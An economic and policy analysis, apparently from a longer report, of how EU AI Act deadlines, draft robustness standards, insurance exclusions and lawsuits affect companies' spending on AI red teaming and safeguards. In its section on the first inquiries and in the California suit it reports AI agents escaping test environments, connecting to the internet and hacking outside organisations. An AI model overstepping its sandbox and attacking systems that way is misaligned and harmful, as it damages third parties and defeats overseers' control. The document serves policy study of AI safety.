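| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
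| High-risk systems sold on their own, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had waited to prepare saved money that others had already spent, so some companies may reasonably gamble on another delay.

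According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before the new date has to comply with the rules only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the system harder to attack.

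The same law also created demand for protection against jailbreaks. The ban on sexual images covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. Developers must keep up with the state of the art and account for foreseeable ways to bypass their safeguards. The law mentions refusal training, guardrails and filters as possible measures. Existing products are not exempt, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that never considered its image generator high-risk may now need to test it against an adaptive attacker.

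### The standards behind the law

Companies that follow an officially recognised European standard can generally presume that they comply with the parts of the Act it covers. The committees that write the standards therefore have considerable influence over what companies buy.

The first standard for the EU AI Act, EN 18286, covers how a company organises and documents its work (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard on attacks is still a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), which appeared in May. The German standards body DIN (2026) took comments on it until 15 July.

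The draft covers testing for poisoning, adversarial examples and leaks of confidential information, as well as red teaming and what testers should assume the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues found that fixed lists of attacks are a poor guide to how a system will perform against adaptive attackers, so a standard that accepted such lists would create a large market for weak tests.

The draft defines prompt injection, which Article 15 does not mention by name. It also lets a company replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable with other measures, if the company justifies the choice in its documents. Some flexibility is sensible, because no known training method makes a language model immune to prompt injection. But a company could also use that flexibility to justify a cheap filter.

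### Comparing a fine with the cost of testing

The maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties*.

Suppose three companies sell hiring software. Each faces a 5 per cent yearly chance of a fine if it does nothing. Writing the required documents costs €50,000 a year and cuts the chance to 2 per cent. Paying skilled people to attack the system costs another €150,000 and cuts it further, to 1 per cent. If a fine is a fifth of the maximum, the savings are as follows.

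| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Assumed fine | Yearly saving from documents (cost €50,000) | Further saving from tests (cost €150,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €300,000 | €60,000 | €1,800 | €600 |
| €400 million | €15 million | €3 million | €90,000 | €30,000 |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €120 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |

The small company buys nothing, the middle one buys only the documents, and the large one buys both. The probabilities are guesses, but the pattern is plausible whenever regulators can check documents more easily than a system's resistance to attack.

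Regulators could change the middle company's choice by running their own attacks on systems. If a weak system then had a 10 per cent chance of a fine regardless of its documents, and a well-tested one had a 1 per cent chance, spending €200,000 on documents and tests together would save €270,000 in expected fines. The Act also directs authorities to consider a company's technical measures when they set a fine, so testing may reduce the size of a fine as well as its likelihood.

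Losing customers may matter more to the small company than fines. If buyers who insist on proof of compliance provide 30 per cent of its revenue, and its profit margin is 20 per cent, losing them would reduce its profit by €600,000 a year. Avoiding that loss would be enough to justify the documents and tests, provided the buyers ask for evidence of both.

The European Commission can fine the largest AI developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for deliberate or negligent breaches, according to its *Article 101* page. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, require changes and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer with sales of $10 billion a year, a quarter of them in the EU, would face a maximum fine of $300 million, but it would lose about as much in sales from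 a six-week withdrawal. The power to order a withdrawal may therefore be the stronger threat, if developers believe the Commission would use it.

### Whether companies bought more protection

There is little public evidence that the Act has changed what companies buy. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers of advanced models have signed its code of practice, which they can use to show compliance, and have discussed their safeguards with its AI Office since 2025. But leading developers were already paying for red teaming for other reasons, so signing the code is weak evidence of additional spending.

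The delay moved the deadline for hiring software by 16 months but left the duties of general-purpose model developers unchanged, so it offers a chance to measure the deadline's effect on demand. If hiring-software companies bought fewer tests in late 2026 while comparable companies outside the EU kept buying, the deadline was probably driving some of the demand. Checking this would require sales figures by type of customer, which sellers rarely publish. The clearest sign so far that a European deadline affects purchases comes from face verification, where a testing laboratory reported that a coming deadline was pushing sellers towards its tests.

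Companies also had a good reason to wait, since they could not know which tests would satisfy the final standard. If a €150,000 test had an even chance of becoming useless once the committee finished, buying early would waste €75,000 on average. A late standard can therefore reduce demand even among companies that intend to comply.

Critics of mandated testing argue that it makes companies buy paperwork, and the middle company in the example does that. The draft standard partly supports the criticism, because it requires companies to document circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests. But the documents can also be useful, since a company that has to list everything its agent can reach may discover that it has given the agent too much access. Whether the Act produces more than paperwork depends mostly on how demanding its acceptance criteria are and whether anyone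 checks the results by attacking the systems.

### The first inquiries

The Commission began using its new powers within weeks. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported in early September that the Commission had sent questionnaires to dozens of companies around the world, mostly about safety and copyright. Nemko Digital, which sells compliance services, reported that the requests to selected developers of advanced models also covered cybersecurity.

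The most serious cases involve agents that left their test environments. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public.

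These incidents were not adversarial attacks on the models, since no outsider tricked the agents. The incidents create demand mainly for secure test environments, monitoring and ways to stop an agent, rather than for adversarial robustness. Some of these products also help against attacks, because the same monitoring can catch an agent that misbehaves on its own and one that follows an attacker's instructions.

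In October, the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The dispute is about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources add that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

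The lawyers' argument is reasonable, because a research exemption means little if it disappears whenever an experiment goes wrong. The Commission's position also makes practical sense, since people outside the laboratory suffer the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. If the lawyers win, the Act would give developers less reason to pay for protection before release, when they often run models with fewer safeguards. A win for the Commission would make testing more expensive, and small developers might do less of it.

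Politics may also weaken the threat of a fine. Bloomberg notes that the inquiries could increase tension with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A developer that expects its government to intervene will give much less weight to the maximum fine.

### Insurers withdraw

Many companies once had unplanned insurance for AI losses because policies written for data breaches or software errors could also cover those caused by AI. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are now trying to define what they cover, sometimes by explicitly covering AI losses but more often by excluding them.

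In July 2025, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use, published forms that let insurers exclude losses from generative AI starting in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any machine-learning system able to create content or responses, including text, images and code, so it would apply to most chatbots and agents.

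Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 state-level filings of AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files in 40 states probably adds at least 40 to the count. The figures show that insurers want the option to exclude AI, but because they count filings rather than policies, they don't measure how many customers have lost cover.

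The standard exclusions also apply to general liability insurance, which mainly pays when a business injures people or damages their property. A company whose assistant leaked its emails would usually claim on a cyber policy instead. Another law firm, Jones Day (2026), says that cyber or property policies may still pay when an AI failure interrupts business. The exclusions therefore probably matter more for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice than for a prompt injection that steals data.

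Some insurers go much further. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote a clause that excludes claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence" by the customer. Read literally, the clause could remove cover for an ordinary dispute just because an employee had drafted a letter with a chatbot. Both lawyers represent policyholders, so they have a reason to stress the broadest reading, but the wording supports their concern.

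### How insurance changes the budget

An exclusion can increase spending on protection because the firm has to bear the loss itself. In the example used to explain Gordon and Loeb's simpler formula, a firm had an expected loss of $500,000 and spent about $123,600 on protection. If an insurer paid 80 per cent of any loss and did not check the firm's security, the firm's own expected loss would fall to $100,000, and its optimal spending under the formula would be zero. If the insurer excluded AI losses, the firm would go back to spending $123,600.

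An insurer can get the same result by making protection a condition of cover instead of withdrawing. If the firm spent $123,600 on protection, the expected loss would fall to $223,600, and the insurer's share of it would fall from $400,000 to $178,900. The insurer could then lower the premium by up to about $221,100 without being worse off, and the firm would accept any reduction above about $68,300, so both would gain from a reduction between those amounts.

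That deal requires the insurer to know whether the protection works, so the problem of hidden quality arises again. An insurer has more reason than a seller to find out, because it pays when the product fails. It can also compare claims across many customers, which no single customer can do.

Certificates are meant to solve this problem. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is an attempt to combine audits with insurance. If the same company sets the standard and bears some of the losses, it loses money when the standard is too weak, so it has a better incentive than a laboratory that earns a fee regardless of later losses. The incentive disappears if the company passes the losses on to other insurers, or if it earns more from certificates than it could lose on claims.

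For years, many sellers of ordinary cyber-insurance relied on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves, and competition discouraged them from asking for more. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many began to require measures such as a second proof of identity at login and separate backups. Insurers can check those measures fairly easily and know that they reduce common attacks. Resistance to prompt injection is harder to check, and it can change whenever a developer updates the model, so a yearly questionnaire would be a poor guide to it.

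### Why one shared model is hard to insure

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million to an attack on its AI assistant. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so a reserve of about that size is enough.

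Suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, so that an attack works on all of them or on none. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining one. If investors want 5 per cent a year for money they could lose, keeping $1 billion available costs $50 million a year. The insurer would have to charge each company about $60,000 a year to cover an expected loss of $10,000, compared with about $11,000 if losses were independent and it held a $20 million reserve. Few companies would pay the higher price, and an insurer that charged the lower one could go bankrupt.

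Real cases fall between these extremes. EchoLeak affected a widely used assistant, but an attacker would have had to write to each target and collect its data. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is closer to the extreme of simultaneous losses, because every business that relied on the model lost it at once. An insurer covering lost income would have faced those claims together, although many customers could switch to another model.

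Insurers also lack a record of past losses, and a weakness that a supplier has already fixed is a poor guide to the next one. Excluding AI losses is a sensible response to a risk that an insurer cannot estimate, even if the average loss turns out to be small.

Shared models also make prevention cheaper. If $1 million of red teaming halved the 1 per cent chance of the common attack, it would save the insurer $5 million a year on average. A company that insured all the customers would pay for it. In practice, several insurers would benefit from one insurer's tests, so each would prefer that another paid. The developer would also have to act on the results, but it is not the insurer's customer.

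### California's suit against OpenAI

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for harm to people it has no contract with. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

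California claims that OpenAI's conduct and its statements about safety broke a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation.

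The penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californian users who had read a misleading promise about safety, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Court-ordered changes to testing could cost more than the smaller penalty and might affect spending more directly.

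OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This does not answer the claim that OpenAI's testing was careless, since the whole industry could be careless, but it raises a fair question about what a court should compare OpenAI with. If the legal standard is what others in the industry do, a developer need only match the industry's low average spending.

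The suit could also make developers less open. Bonta uses OpenAI's own count of incidents against it, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state cites the company's past warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. A lawyer might advise the next developer to measure and promise less. European rules reduce this problem because authorities setting a fine for breaking the high-risk rules are supposed to consider whether the company reported the breach itself. California could do something similar by asking for lower penalties when a developer discloses an incident promptly.

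Before California sued, OpenAI had promised to spend significantly more on safeguards in response to the incident, so the suit did not prompt the promise. Fear of lawsuits may still have contributed, since at least eight other states had already sued the company over harm they say ChatGPT does to children and adults. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued the company, over a mass school shooting.

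No court has yet ruled on the California claims. If the state wins, the reasoning could extend to jailbreaks, because a developer that releases a model it knows is easy to misuse also exposes strangers to a foreseeable risk. Public test results, such as FAR.AI's on Grok 4.5, would make it harder for a developer to deny knowing about a model's weakness. A victim would still have to show that the jailbreak contributed to the harm, which is difficult when the attacker could have got the same help from a free model.
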